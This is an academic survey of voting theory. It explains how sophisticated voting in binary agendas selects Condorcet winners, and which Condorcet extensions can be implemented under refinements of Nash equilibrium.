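Legislatures usually hold a series of votes, each between two courses of action, such as amending a bill or leaving it unchanged, rather than asking members for rankings. If voters know one another's rankings and look ahead, any such series picks the Condorcet winner, provided the winner is a possible result. A series of votes also produces an outcome in states like Z, so it can deliver a Condorcet extension on all profiles. With few exceptions, no mechanism can do that in Nash equilibrium, but voters who look ahead are predicted to play only some of the Nash equilibria.

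### Looking ahead in a tree of votes

A binary agenda is a tree of majority votes. Each vote has two possible results, and each result leads either to another vote or to a final outcome. The same alternative may be the outcome at several endpoints. In an amendment agenda, voters compare two alternatives, then compare the winner with a third, and so on. *Complexities of Majority Voting* describes amendment agendas as the usual kind in Anglo-American legislatures. In a successive agenda, voters decide whether to accept the first alternative. If they reject it, they vote on whether to accept the second, and so on.

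In 1969 Robin Farquharson introduced sophisticated voting, the standard account of strategic behaviour in such trees. Suppose the number of voters is odd, rankings are strict and everyone knows everyone's ranking. At a last vote, nobody has a reason to vote against the outcome they prefer, so the outcome the majority prefers wins. Voters can foresee this, so we can replace each last vote with its result. The votes just before it then become choices between two known outcomes. Repeating this step back to the start, a method called backward induction, gives one outcome for the whole agenda.

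If x is the Condorcet winner, the outcome is x from every point in the tree where x can still be reached. This holds at an endpoint labelled x. At any earlier such point, at least one of the two branches contains x, and by induction that branch leads to x. The other branch leads either to x or to some y, and a majority prefers x to y, so the outcome is x in both cases. The sequence of votes therefore selects x if x appears anywhere in the tree.

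The voters need to look ahead for this to work. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, describes three people who choose a restaurant by voting first on price and then on cuisine. Suppose they have these rankings:

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | expensive Italian | cheap Italian | expensive American | cheap American |
| 2 | expensive American | cheap Italian | expensive Italian | cheap American |
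| 3 | cheap Italian | cheap American | expensive Italian | expensive American |

Cheap Italian is the Condorcet winner. If everyone votes for the price of their favourite restaurant, "expensive" wins by two to one and the group then chooses expensive Italian. But if the voters look ahead, they see that Italian will win the second vote at either price. Person 2 prefers cheap Italian to expensive Italian and so votes for "cheap", which makes cheap Italian the final choice.

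### The four states

The table covers the agenda "a against b, then the winner against c". It shows the result of each possible second vote, what the voters are really choosing between in the first vote, and the outcome. The last column shows what happens if they treat the first vote as a plain choice between a and b.

| State | a against c | b against c | Real choice in the first vote | Outcome | Outcome without looking ahead |
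|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | b | a or b | a | a |
| B | c | b | c or b | b | b |
| C | c | c | c either way | c | c |
| Z | c | b | c or b | b | c |

In state Z, voter 1 has the ranking abc. Since a would lose to c in the second vote, voter 1 supports b in the first vote and so avoids c, their last choice.

Changing the order in which the alternatives enter does not affect the outcome in states A, B and C, because the induction argument does not depend on the shape of the tree. In state Z the outcome depends on the order. It is c if a enters last and a if b enters last. In each case the outcome is the alternative that would lose a direct vote between the first two. Voters who do not look ahead always choose the alternative that enters last in state Z.

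Nash equilibrium alone does not guarantee these results. In state A, the rankings are abc, bac and cab. Suppose that voters 2 and 3 plan to choose c over a in a second vote. Voter 1 then cannot gain by supporting a in the first vote, so voters 1 and 2 both support b, and b wins. This is a Nash equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing their plan alone. Backward induction excludes such plans because voter 2 prefers a to c, and would regret voting for c if the second vote were between them.

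### Agendas in states without a Condorcet winner

The induction argument also works with the top cycle in place of x. Any member of the top cycle beats every alternative outside it, so the outcome is in the top cycle if the agenda contains one of its members. Nicholas Miller proved results of this kind in 1977, as did Richard McKelvey and Richard Niemi in 1978.

A chair who knows the state can use a successive agenda to obtain any member of the top cycle. In the earlier example with the rankings abcd, bcda and cdab, alternative d beats a, a beats b and b beats c. Suppose the chair asks the voters first to accept or reject d, then to accept or reject a, and finally to choose between b and c. The last vote would give b, so a majority would accept a at the second vote. Since rejecting d would therefore lead to a, a majority accepts d at the first vote. The chair obtains d, although every voter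 prefers c to d.

Amendment agendas never produce such an outcome under sophisticated voting. One alternative covers another if it beats that alternative and everything that alternative beats. Here c covers d, because d beats only a, and c beats both a and d. According to *A social choice function implementable via backward induction* (Coughlan and Le Breton, 1999), an amendment agenda always selects from the uncovered set, which contains the alternatives that nothing covers. If every voter prefers one alternative to another, the first covers the second, so the uncovered set excludes the second.

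Coughlan and Le Breton go further by letting the voters choose the agenda. The voters first use an amendment procedure to select an order, then vote on the alternatives in that order. Deleting all the covered alternatives can cause some of the remaining ones to become covered, but the result is still uncovered after this deletion. Adding more layers, in which voters also choose the order for voting on orders, leads to the ultimate uncovered set, where further deletion has no effect.

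Their result builds on a theorem from Dutta and Sen (1993), in *Implementing generalized Condorcet social choice functions via backward induction*. It states that any rule produced by a generalised binary voting procedure can be implemented by backward induction, in a game where people move one at a time and see all earlier moves. The intuition is that if the two possible outcomes of a vote are known, the majority can secure the one it prefers whatever the others do, so voting aloud in a fixed order leads to the same result as a simultaneous ballot. Sequential voting also removes the equilibria in which everyone votes for the wrong alternative because no single vote matters.

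### Which rules can an agenda implement?

A planner who does not know the state has to use one tree for all states. Her choice of outcome in one cyclic state can therefore limit which outcomes she can choose in another, even if each outcome is in the top cycle of its own state.

Trick's *Small Binary Voting Trees* gives the smallest example. Suppose three voters have the rankings abcd, cdab and dabc in one state. In a second state, they all swap a and b, giving bacd, cdba and dbac. In both states, a and b beat c, c beats d, and d beats a and b, but a beats b in the first state and b beats a in the second. All four alternatives are in the top cycle in both states, so there are 16 ways to choose one alternative for each state. An agenda can achieve only five of these combinations: the same alternative in both states, or a in the first and b in the second.

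The proof starts from the endpoints of a tree, each of which gives the same alternative in both states. Joining an endpoint labelled a with one labelled b gives a in the first state and b in the second. Joining this combination with c changes nothing, since both a and b beat c. Joining it with d gives d in both states. No other combination can arise.

Srivastava and Trick's *Sophisticated voting rules* (1996) determines exactly what an agenda can achieve when there are only two possible states. Horan proved that solving the problem for two states is enough when the number of voters is odd and all majority relations are possible. A single agenda then implements a rule that depends only on the majority relation if and only if, for every pair of majority relations, some agenda gives the right outcome in both. The agendas for different pairs may differ.

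Horan also describes which pairs of outcomes are possible. A set of alternatives is a block if each alternative outside it either beats all its members or loses to all of them. The top cycle divides into the largest possible blocks that are smaller than the whole.

- If the two states have different top cycles, different blocks, or a different majority relation between the blocks, an agenda can combine any member of the first top cycle with any member of the second.
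- If the states agree on all these points, both outcomes must come from the same block, and some agenda that uses only alternatives from that block must be able to produce them.

In Trick's example, the blocks are {a, b}, {c} and {d}, and they form the same cycle in both states. The planner therefore cannot get a in one state and d in the other. She can get a in the first state and b in the second, but not b in the first and a in the second, because any agenda that contains only a and b selects the one the majority prefers.

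Srivastava and Trick had conjectured that checking pairs of majority relations would be enough. Trick states the conjecture for all pairs, and Horan's theorem confirms this version. Horan attributes to Srivastava and Trick a weaker condition that covers only pairs that differ in a single comparison.

With three alternatives, any choice from the top cycle is possible. There are two cyclic majority relations with three possible outcomes each, which makes nine rules. For four alternatives, Trick calculated that the conjecture would allow 5^12 × 3^8 rules, or about 1.6 trillion. That is less than one in a million of the rules that always choose from the top cycle.

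Horan's proof shows that a suitable tree exists but does not construct one, so the theorem does not guarantee a practical agenda. Trick generated trees by computer for the 24 majority relations in which all four alternatives are in the top cycle. Trees with up to 21 endpoints produced 5.6 million of the 244 million possible rules, or about 2 percent. Legislative procedures have much more structure than arbitrary trees, and Horan's *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) characterises the rules that some standard procedures implement.

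### How close can an agenda come to Copeland's rule?

In a state without a Condorcet winner, a planner might want to follow Copeland's rule and pick an alternative that beats the most others. Hervé Moulin showed in 1986 that no agenda can always find such an alternative, and researchers have since studied how close an agenda can come.

Some alternative always beats at least half of its rivals. But a knockout tournament with n alternatives, where n is a power of two, guarantees only that the winner beats log2(n) rivals, one in each round. *Computing with voting trees* (Iglesias, Ince and Loh, 2012) raises this guarantee to about √(2n). With 1,024 alternatives, the knockout winner is guaranteed to beat 10 rivals and the winner under their method at least 44, while the alternative that beats the most rivals beats at least 512.

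The construction starts from an agenda for n alternatives whose winner always beats at least k others. It then adds k + 1 new alternatives, including one called z.

1. Apply the old agenda to every group of n alternatives that does not include z. These groups have at least k + 1 different winners. If there were only k, the n alternatives that never won would themselves form a group, and one of them would have to win it.
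2. Match z against each of these winners, and let the winners of these matches compete until one alternative remains.
3. If z beats all its opponents, it has at least k + 1 victories. Otherwise, the final winner is one of the alternatives that beat z. It already had k victories in its own group, so it now has k + 1.

Repeating these steps raises the guarantee by one each time but requires a huge tree. Felix Fischer, Ariel Procaccia and Alex Samorodnitsky proved that no agenda can guarantee more than about three quarters of the highest number of victories when the number of alternatives n is large, or roughly 3n/8 in the worst case.

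In *The performance guarantee of randomized perfect voting trees*, Long and Wagner (2019) studied balanced trees in which each endpoint gets an alternative drawn at random with equal probability. They proved that very deep trees of this kind cannot guarantee a winner that beats any fixed share of the alternatives. Part of the reason is that if three groups of alternatives form a cycle, the likely winner keeps rotating among the groups as the tree gets deeper, and a group can win even if its members beat few others. At the time, the best known guarantee was still of the order of √n.

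None of these limits affects states with a Condorcet winner, since any agenda that contains the winner selects it.

### Eliminating one alternative per round

An agenda does not treat alternatives alike, because someone has to choose their places in the tree. *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting* (Bag, Sabourian and Winter, 2007) studies procedures in which all remaining alternatives compete in every round. In its main example, "weakest link" voting, each voter names one alternative, the group eliminates the one with the fewest votes, and everyone votes again until one is left. A fixed rule breaks ties.

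Their prediction uses three conditions. The voters' plans must be a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that the voters never reach. No voter may cast a weakly dominated vote, which is one that some other vote matches or beats in all cases and beats in at least one, given how people will vote in later rounds. And the equilibrium must be Markov, so that votes depend only on which alternatives remain. Bag and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if there are enough voters relative to the number of alternatives, and that every such equilibrium elects the Condorcet winner.

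The proof works backwards from the final round. With two alternatives left, the majority's choice wins. Now suppose more are left and x is the Condorcet winner among them. If x survives the current round, it wins in the end. If the group eliminates x, the remaining alternatives are known, and the Markov condition determines the eventual winner, y. Every voter is therefore choosing between x and y. For those who prefer x, voting for x dominates any other vote. They form a majority, so x cannot come last.

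Bag and colleagues give an example with three voters whose rankings are yxzw, zxyw and wxzy. The Condorcet winner is x, but nobody ranks it first. If everyone votes for their favourite, x gets no votes and is eliminated immediately. Voters who look ahead realise that z would then win, since z beats both y and w. Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to z, so they vote for x instead of their favourites, and x survives.

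The result extends to round-by-round versions of the Borda count, approval voting and many other rules, as long as any majority can protect an alternative from elimination by coordinating its votes. Voting against one alternative in each round does not meet this condition. Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2009) report in *Multi-stage voting, sequential elimination and Condorcet consistency* that when voters behave strategically, the outcome is always in the top cycle, even if there is no Condorcet winner.

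The result can fail to hold if the procedure changes slightly. It does not hold if the first round eliminates all but two alternatives. It also does not hold under the exhaustive ballot, which was used to choose Olympic host cities. The exhaustive ballot differs from weakest link voting only in that an alternative with more than half of the votes wins immediately, so voters who have settled on the wrong alternative have no later round in which to correct the mistake.

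### Who puts the Condorcet winner on the agenda?

All these results assume that the Condorcet winner is one of the options, but someone who controls the proposals can leave it out. Suppose a committee's budget will be zero unless the committee accepts the chair's single proposal, and each member prefers budgets closer to their own ideal. If the median member's ideal is 10 million, a budget of 10 million is the Condorcet winner. But a chair who wants to spend as much as possible can propose just under 20 million and win a majority, because the median member and everyone with a higher ideal prefer that to zero.

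Palfrey describes a 1984 experiment by Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller that tested this prediction. Under an open agenda, committees often chose the median member's ideal outcome. When one member controlled the proposals, outcomes moved in that member's favour, though less far than backward induction predicts. It made no difference whether this member could make one proposal or several. The groups could discuss and haggle at length, so the experiment did not isolate how people vote.

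*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach 2025) removes the fixed proposer. The alternatives lie on a line, members prefer those closer to their own ideal, and everyone knows everyone's ideal. Each member chooses either to make a proposal or to keep their vote. If only one member makes a proposal, it passes automatically. If several do, two of the proposals are drawn at random, and the members who kept their votes choose between them by majority. If nobody makes a proposal, one member's ideal is chosen at random.

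With an odd number of members, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member makes a proposal, and it passes without a vote. The median member gets their ideal outcome and has no reason to leave the choice to chance. If someone on the left made a rival proposal further left, they would give up their own vote, and the right would then have a majority that prefers the median's proposal.

Bad equilibria can occur when the number of members is even. Suppose four members have the ideals −4, −3, 3 and 4, and the two at the extremes propose their own ideals. The other two split their votes, so a coin toss decides between −4 and 4. Gersbach shows that nobody gains by deviating, even though −3 and 3 are both more moderate choices. When the number of members is odd, there is no other equilibrium with one or two proposers, but ruling out equilibria with three or more requires extra conditions.

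A second version has a unique equilibrium. It adds an artificial voter if the number of members is even, and the winner of each vote faces another randomly drawn proposal until only one proposal is left. The uniqueness proof also assumes that members who are indifferent between proposing and voting choose to vote.

In the version with only one vote, truthful voting follows from excluding weakly dominated votes. In the version with several rounds, voters might support a proposal they like less to influence a later round, but Gersbach's proof assumes they vote truthfully each time. The proof relies on *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024), which finds that sincere and sophisticated voting lead to the same winner in a related procedure.

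For the utilities that Gersbach uses, we can check directly that looking ahead does no harm. A member with ideal θ gets utility −(x − θ)² from an outcome x. Let x be the proposal closest to the ideal of the median voter, and suppose that rejecting it would lead to a lottery Y over the others. The member's gain from keeping x is

E[(Y − θ)²] − (x − θ)² = E[Y²] − x² + 2θ(x − E[Y]),

where E means the average over the lottery. As a function of θ, this is a straight line. It is positive for the median voter, who prefers x to every other proposal, so it is also positive for everyone on at least one side of the median. A majority therefore keeps x. The conclusion does not require truthful voting, but it does require voters not to cast dominated votes and to know one another's ideals well enough to predict the later rounds.

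### Do people vote as backward induction predicts?

Michael Levine and Charles Plott, in 1977 and 1978, and Linda Cohen and colleagues, in 1978, ran the earliest laboratory tests. They used complicated agendas, including some that divided a question into parts like the choice of restaurant. Participants knew only their own payoffs. They could discuss their preferences but could not make threats or offer one another payments. Palfrey notes that sophisticated voting is a natural benchmark under these conditions but a doubtful equilibrium prediction, because the theory assumes that voters know one another's rankings.

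Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, had committees vote through a fixed series of binary decisions. At first people voted without looking ahead, but they voted more strategically as they gained experience. Keeping preferences the same from one meeting to the next encouraged strategic voting more than publicly announcing how many voters had each type of preference. This suggests that people learn to look ahead by seeing where a vote leads, and that knowing how many voters hold each preference is not enough.

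An amendment agenda selects the Condorcet winner if all voters are myopic or if all look ahead, because the Condorcet winner wins every vote once it enters. It can fail if only some voters are myopic. In state B the rankings are abc, bca and cba, and b is the Condorcet winner. Suppose voter 1 is myopic and voter 3 looks ahead. In the first vote of the agenda above, voter 1 supports a because they prefer it to b, and voter 3 supports a because they know that c will then win. So a defeats b, and c defeats a. This cannot happen if b enters last, because voters then choose directly between b and the remaining alternative, but the planner does not know in advance which alternative is the Condorcet winner.

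Voters also respond to the size of their gains, which a majority relation does not record. In another experiment by Eavey and Miller, three-person committees could choose either the outcome that majority-rule theory predicted or one that gave everyone a reasonable payoff. They chose the fair outcome in eight of ten cases. Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein offered an explanation that does not involve fairness. People may not bother to form a majority against an outcome if they would gain less than some threshold. Using a threshold estimated from their own experiment, they found that both outcomes in Eavey and Miller's experiment were stable.

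The best-known legislative case has the same form as the agenda above. In 1956 the US House of Representatives considered a bill to provide federal aid for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. Members first chose between the amended bill and the original, then between the winner and no bill. The amendment passed by 225 votes to 192, and the amended bill then failed by 224 to 194. Nearly a hundred Republicans voted for the amendment and against the bill.

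If a majority would have preferred the original bill to none, the majorities formed the same cycle as in state Z, with the amended bill as a, the original as b and no bill as c. Sophisticated voting would then have led to the original bill, but the House ended up with no bill, as myopic voting predicts. Arthur Denzau, William Riker and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1985 that supporters of school aid may have understood this and still voted for the amendment, because they could not have explained a vote against it to their constituents. John Gilmour, in *The Powell Amendment Voting Cycle: An Obituary* (2001), disputes that there was a cycle. If the original bill would also have failed, the majorities were those of state C. Both branches then led to no bill, so the vote on the amendment could not affect the result.

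## Do other equilibrium concepts allow Condorcet extensions to be implemented?

When voters look ahead, the agenda "a against b, then the winner against c" leads to b in state Z and to a in state A. No mechanism can produce both outcomes in Nash equilibrium, because the plans that lead to b in Z are still a Nash equilibrium in A. But these plans have voter 2 choosing c over a if those two meet in the second vote, which makes sense given voter 2's ranking in Z (bca) but not in A (bac).

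A refinement of Nash equilibrium keeps only the equilibria that meet some further requirement, such as that voters' plans be sensible at every later vote. A change of state can eliminate a refined equilibrium even if all the Nash equilibria remain, so Maskin monotonicity is no longer necessary for implementation. Refinements can also eliminate equilibria that the planner wants to keep, but Maskin and Sjöström think refinements help more often than they hurt in practice.

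### Subgame-perfect equilibrium

An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the voters' plans form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, which is the condition used above for weakest link voting. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed that with at least one private good, such as money, mechanisms with at most three stages can implement almost any rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium. Voters who choose among fixed alternatives usually have no money at stake, so their case requires a more general result.

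Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen found one in 1990. Suppose a rule picks a in state S but not in state T. Their condition requires a chain of outcomes that starts with a, with a voter assigned to every outcome except the last. The same voter may appear more than once. The chain must satisfy three requirements:

- In S, each of these voters likes their own outcome at least as much as the next one in the chain.
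- In T, the last of these voters prefers the final outcome to their own.
- In T, none of these voters ranks their own outcome first.

There is also a fourth, technical requirement, which is unnecessary when rankings are strict.

Vartiainen (2007) explains in *Subgame perfect implementation* where the chain comes from. In S, some equilibrium plans lead to a. Since a must not be an equilibrium outcome in T, some voter gains in T by deviating from these plans. In S, the same deviation leads to an outcome that this voter does not prefer to a. If the plans that follow the deviation are also an equilibrium in T, they lead to the same outcome, so the voter must prefer it to a in T, and the chain ends. If they are not, someone gains in T by deviating from those later plans, and the argument repeats. The chain must end because the game has finitely many stages.

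For the agenda above, the chain from Z to A is b, c, a, with voter 1 assigned to b and voter 2 to c. Voter 1 could support a in the first vote. In Z this leads to c, which voter 1 likes less than b. In A it leads to a, because voter 2 now prefers a to c. Preferences change only between a and c, and neither is the outcome in Z, but the chain connects this change to b. If every chain had to end after one step, the condition would be Maskin monotonicity.

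Abreu and Sen proved that their condition is necessary, and that it is sufficient for three or more voters when combined with no veto power. Vartiainen then gave a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. When rankings are strict, we can replace no veto power with the much weaker requirement that the rule pick any alternative that all voters rank first.

### A simple test when the mechanism can draw lots

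Checking every possible chain is laborious. Vartiainen (2006), in *Subgame perfect implementation of voting rules via randomized mechanisms*, shows that the condition becomes much simpler if the mechanism may draw lots when voters depart from equilibrium. Suppose there are at least three voters with strict rankings, they maximise expected utility, and every alternative wins in some state. Some mechanism then implements a rule that depends only on rankings if and only if the rule passes this test:

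If the rule picks a in state S, and each voter ranks a either last in S or first in T, the rule also picks a in T.

The test is necessary because, without it, a chain that starts with a could never reach another outcome. The voter assigned to a must not rank it first in T, so this voter ranks it last in S. The next outcome must be no better for this voter in S, so it is a again, and the same holds at every later step.

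To see why it is sufficient, suppose that some voter i ranks a neither last in S nor first in T. In S, voter i prefers a to a lottery that almost always picks i's last choice in that state but gives every other alternative a small chance, so this lottery can follow a in the chain. The two states differ, so some voter j ranks some c above some b in S and b above c in T. Moving a little of c's probability to b gives a second lottery, which j likes less than the first in S and more in T, so it can end the chain. Neither lottery is anyone's first choice, because each leaves every alternative possible. Lotteries can therefore connect a to a change in any voter's ranking of any pair.

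### Which Condorcet extensions pass

Vartiainen proves that a rule passes the test if it includes the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and never picks an alternative that a majority ranks last. Suppose the rule picks a in S, and every voter ranks a last in S or first in T. Then the voters who rank a last in S are not a majority. If the number of voters is odd, the others are a majority, and they all rank a first in T. So a is the Condorcet winner in T, and the rule picks it.

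With an even number of voters, exactly half might rank a last in S while the other half rank it first in T. Then a is only a weak Condorcet winner, and the argument needs the stronger assumption that the rule never picks an alternative that at least half of the voters rank last.

For a Condorcet extension defined on all profiles, it is also necessary never to pick an alternative that a majority ranks last. Suppose the extension picks a in state S although a majority ranks a last. Let T be a state in which that majority ranks b first and everyone else ranks a first. The test requires the extension to pick a in T, but it must pick b, the Condorcet winner there.

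With three alternatives and an odd number of voters, every Condorcet extension passes the test. An alternative that a majority ranks last loses to both of the others, so the winner between those two is the Condorcet winner. The planner can therefore choose any outcome in state Z, whereas every choice there rules out implementation in Nash equilibrium.

With more alternatives, whether a Condorcet extension passes depends on the extension. The top cycle and the uncovered set pass for any number of voters. When the number of voters is odd, any rule that always selects from the top cycle also passes, since a majority-last alternative loses to every other alternative and so cannot be in the top cycle. Black's rule passes too, because a majority-last alternative has a negative Borda score and all scores sum to zero, so some other alternative scores higher.

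### Rules that fail

Maximin, which Vartiainen calls the Simpson rule, can pick an alternative that most voters rank last. The following example adapts one of his so that there are no ties. Nine voters choose among a, b, c and e:

| Number of voters | Ranking in S | Ranking in T |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | abce | abce |
| 2 | bcae | abce |
| 1 | cabe | acbe |
| 1 | eabc | eabc |
| 1 | ebca | eabc |
| 2 | ecab | eacb |

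In S, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by six votes to three. All three beat e, but only by five to four, so e's worst defeat is the narrowest and maximin picks e. In T, a moves above b and c in every ranking and becomes the Condorcet winner. The test still requires the rule to keep e, because five voters rank e last in S and the other four rank it first in T. Those four don't want to change the outcome. None of the five can change it, because if one of them could bring about anything else in S, e would not have been an equilibrium outcome there.

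Copeland's rule is a less clear case. Vartiainen considers four voters, two with the ranking abc and two with cba. All pairwise votes are ties, so the rule picks all three alternatives. If the last two voters change to cab, a beats b and still ties with c, so the rule picks only a. But two voters rank c last in the first state and the other two rank it first in the second, so the test requires c as well. Vartiainen adds that the failure does not require an even number of voters, which seems to be wrong for strict rankings. With an odd number, an alternative that a majority ranks last loses to every other alternative, so Copeland's rule never picks it and passes by his theorem.

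The Kramer rule also fails, but Vartiainen's version of it is not a Condorcet extension. It picks the alternative with the largest vote in any single comparison. If four voters have the ranking abc and one has bca, it picks b because all five prefer b to c, even though four of them rank a first.

Scoring rules give points for positions in a ranking, and none passes for every number of voters. Vartiainen proves this with 12 voters and three alternatives. Let the positions be worth s1, s2 and s3 points, where s1 ≥ s2 ≥ s3 and s1 > s3. In each step below, every voter ranks c either first or last, so if c wins, it must still win after voters change the order of a and b.

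1. Four voters have abc, four have cab and four have cba, so c wins. If the cba voters change to cab, c must still have at least as many points as a. This requires s1 + s3 ≥ 2s2.
2. Six voters have abc and six have cba. By the first step, a and c tie for the win. If the cba voters change to cab, c must still win, which requires s3 ≥ s2. So s2 equals s3, and the rule is plurality.
3. Four voters have abc, four have bac and four have cab, which is a three-way tie under plurality. If the bac voters change to abc, c must still win, but a now has eight first places and c has four.

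However, some rules that are not Condorcet extensions also pass the test. One is plurality with a runoff between the top two candidates, the system used in French presidential elections. It can eliminate the Condorcet winner in the first round.

### Voters who avoid dominated actions

In an undominated Nash equilibrium, nobody uses a weakly dominated action, which is one that some other action never does worse than and sometimes does better than. When an alternative rises in a voter's ranking, an action that supported it is still a best response to the others' actions, but it can become weakly dominated.

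Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava showed in 1991 that, with three or more voters and strict rankings, a mechanism can implement in undominated Nash equilibrium any rule that depends only on rankings and satisfies no veto power. Every Condorcet extension, including maximin, meets both conditions and can therefore be implemented.

In the version of their mechanism that Maskin and Sjöström describe, each voter reports their own ranking twice, once by itself and once as part of a report on everyone's rankings. In certain cases, the planner uses one of these two reports to choose between two alternatives for the voter. A false stand-alone report can only hurt the voter, so it is dominated. Each voter also names a number, and a higher number makes the planner more likely to use the stand-alone report. A voter who lies about their own ranking in the report on everyone therefore always does better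 by naming a higher number.

This last step is the weak point, because the mechanism excludes a lie only by having no highest number. Every number is dominated by a higher one, so a voter who lies has no best number to choose. In 1992, Matthew Jackson proposed that planners use only bounded mechanisms, in which every dominated action is dominated by some undominated action. Vartiainen reports that, according to Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava, no bounded mechanism implements the top cycle in undominated Nash equilibrium, but one does implement plurality.

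A related refinement, trembling-hand perfection, requires plans to remain sensible if others occasionally make mistakes. Tomas Sjöström's mechanism for it is finite. It works for rules that satisfy no veto power and never pick an alternative that all voters but one rank last.

### Letting equilibrium be random

Mezzetti and Renou (2010), in *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, keep Nash equilibrium but change the definition of implementation. Maskin's definition requires each alternative that the rule picks to be the certain outcome of some equilibrium. Mezzetti and Renou require only that it occur with positive probability in some equilibrium, and that no equilibrium ever produce an alternative the rule does not pick.

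The necessary condition is then weak set-monotonicity. For strict rankings, it says that if no chosen alternative falls relative to any other alternative in any voter's ranking, the rule must still choose all of them. Maskin monotonicity, by contrast, applies to each chosen alternative separately. With three or more voters and strict rankings, weak set-monotonicity and no veto power are together sufficient.

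The top cycle satisfies both. If none of its members falls, no voter has changed the order of any two members, since one of them would then have fallen. The majorities among the members are therefore the same as before, and the members still beat every alternative outside it, so the top cycle has not changed.

In state Z, their mechanism draws a, b or c with equal probability when everyone names the state correctly. If everyone names Z when the true state is C, where voter 1's ranking is acb instead of abc, voter 1 may ask the planner to move some probability from b to c. The planner allows this request because it would hurt voter 1 in Z. In C, however, voter 1 gains from it, so it is not an equilibrium for everyone to name Z. In Maskin's version, a must be the certain outcome of some equilibrium in Z, and it remains an equilibrium if voter 1 swaps b and c in the ranking.

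For rules that always pick a single alternative, weak set-monotonicity is the same as Maskin monotonicity, so replacing Maskin monotonicity with the weaker condition does not help Condorcet extensions of this kind. Maximin also fails weak set-monotonicity. It sometimes picks a single alternative even though a majority prefers another, and that other alternative becomes the Condorcet winner if the same majority moves it to the top.

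### Accepting a small chance of error

Hitoshi Matsushima, and Abreu and Sen, studied virtual implementation, which requires only that the right alternative win with probability as close to one as the planner likes. With three or more voters who maximise expected utility and are not indifferent among all the alternatives, a mechanism can virtually implement any rule that depends only on preferences, including every Condorcet extension.

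Suppose the planner wants a in state Z and c in state C. In Z she aims for a lottery that gives a 98 percent and b and c 1 percent each. When the state changes to C, voter 1 moves c above b. Alternative a does not fall in voter 1's ranking, but the lottery does, because moving 1 percent from b to c would make it worse for voter 1 in Z and better in C. A voter's change of mind about any two alternatives affects every lottery that includes both, so a rule that picks only lotteries that give every alternative a positive probability is monotonic. No veto power holds automatically, because every voter would prefer a lottery with a little more weight on their favourite.

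Abreu and Matsushima later designed mechanisms that don't use integer games. In these mechanisms, voters reach the intended outcome by repeatedly discarding actions that are certain to be worse than others. Glazer and Perry turned this into a finite game in which voters move one at a time (*Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*, 1994).

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) repeats two objections to the virtual approach. First, the approach relies on voters evaluating lotteries exactly according to expected utility theory, and small departures can undermine it. Second, the planner must commit to carrying out whatever outcome the lottery selects, even if everyone knows it is bad. Bad outcomes sometimes occur in equilibrium under this approach, whereas the other approaches use them only as threats.

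### Voters with a slight preference for honesty

In *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals* (2012), Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen instead assume that at least one voter is partially honest, meaning that they tell the truth whenever lying would not lead to a better outcome. If there are at least three voters, every rule that satisfies no veto power can then be implemented, even if the planner does not know who the honest voter is. These rules again include all Condorcet extensions.

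A mechanism of this kind resembles Maskin's canonical one, except that a single dissenter can never change the outcome. Suppose the true state is A but everyone names B. The honest voter switches to A because doing so loses them nothing. The others still agree on B, but any of them could now break the agreement and use the integer game to get their favourite. They all refrain only if the outcome is already their favourite, in which case it is acceptable by no veto power.

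The integer game remains, and Holden, Kartik and Tercieux, who also study preferences for honesty, regard such games as unappealing. They note that general proofs that monotonicity suffices for implementation have relied on such games or similar devices.

The table compares these approaches for at least three voters when all strict rankings are possible.

| Equilibrium concept | What the rule must satisfy | Condorcet extensions it admits |
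|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maskin monotonicity, and in Maskin's theorem no veto power | None, except with four voters and three alternatives |
| Subgame-perfect, with lotteries off the equilibrium path | Vartiainen's test | For odd numbers of voters, all that never pick a majority-last alternative |
| Undominated Nash | Dependence on rankings only, no veto power | All |
| Mixed Nash | Weak set-monotonicity, no veto power | The top cycle, but not maximin or any single-valued extension |
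| Virtual Nash | Dependence on preferences only | All, with a small chance of error |
| Nash with a partially honest voter | No veto power | All |

### Threats and renegotiation

The planner chooses the mechanism but not how people behave in it, so a generous equilibrium concept is useful only if it predicts behaviour. In Vartiainen's construction, a voter who challenges a false agreement can trigger a lottery that almost always selects that voter's last choice. Nobody triggers it in equilibrium, but someone might by mistake, and few electorates would accept a constitution that allowed this. A planner who only wants some alternative from the uncovered set can avoid lotteries by using a sequence of majority votes. Vartiainen observes that his positive results closely parallel those for backward induction, and concludes that integer games may not matter much for voting.

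Threatening a bad outcome also stops working if people can agree to replace it. Maskin and Sjöström give a two-person example by Maskin and John Moore. Person 1 always has the ranking acb. Person 2 has cab in one state, where the planner wants a, and bac in the other, where she wants b. If outcomes could not be replaced, the planner could let person 2 choose between a and b. But in the first state both people prefer c to b. If they would replace b with c, person 2 chooses b in order to get c, and no other mechanism works either. If they would replace b with a instead, letting person 2 choose still works.

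This argument works only if everyone prefers the replacement. Large electorates with opposed interests will rarely agree on one, so the objection is more serious for contracts between two firms than for most votes.

### Small doubts about the state

All these concepts assume that voters know the state. Aghion and colleagues show that if a rule violates Maskin monotonicity, then for any finite mechanism that implements it in subgame-perfect equilibrium when everyone knows the state, arbitrarily small doubts about the state can create an additional equilibrium with a wrong outcome. This result applies to any Condorcet extension that needs a refinement, because all such extensions violate Maskin monotonicity. Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely had proved a similar result for undominated Nash equilibrium in 2003.

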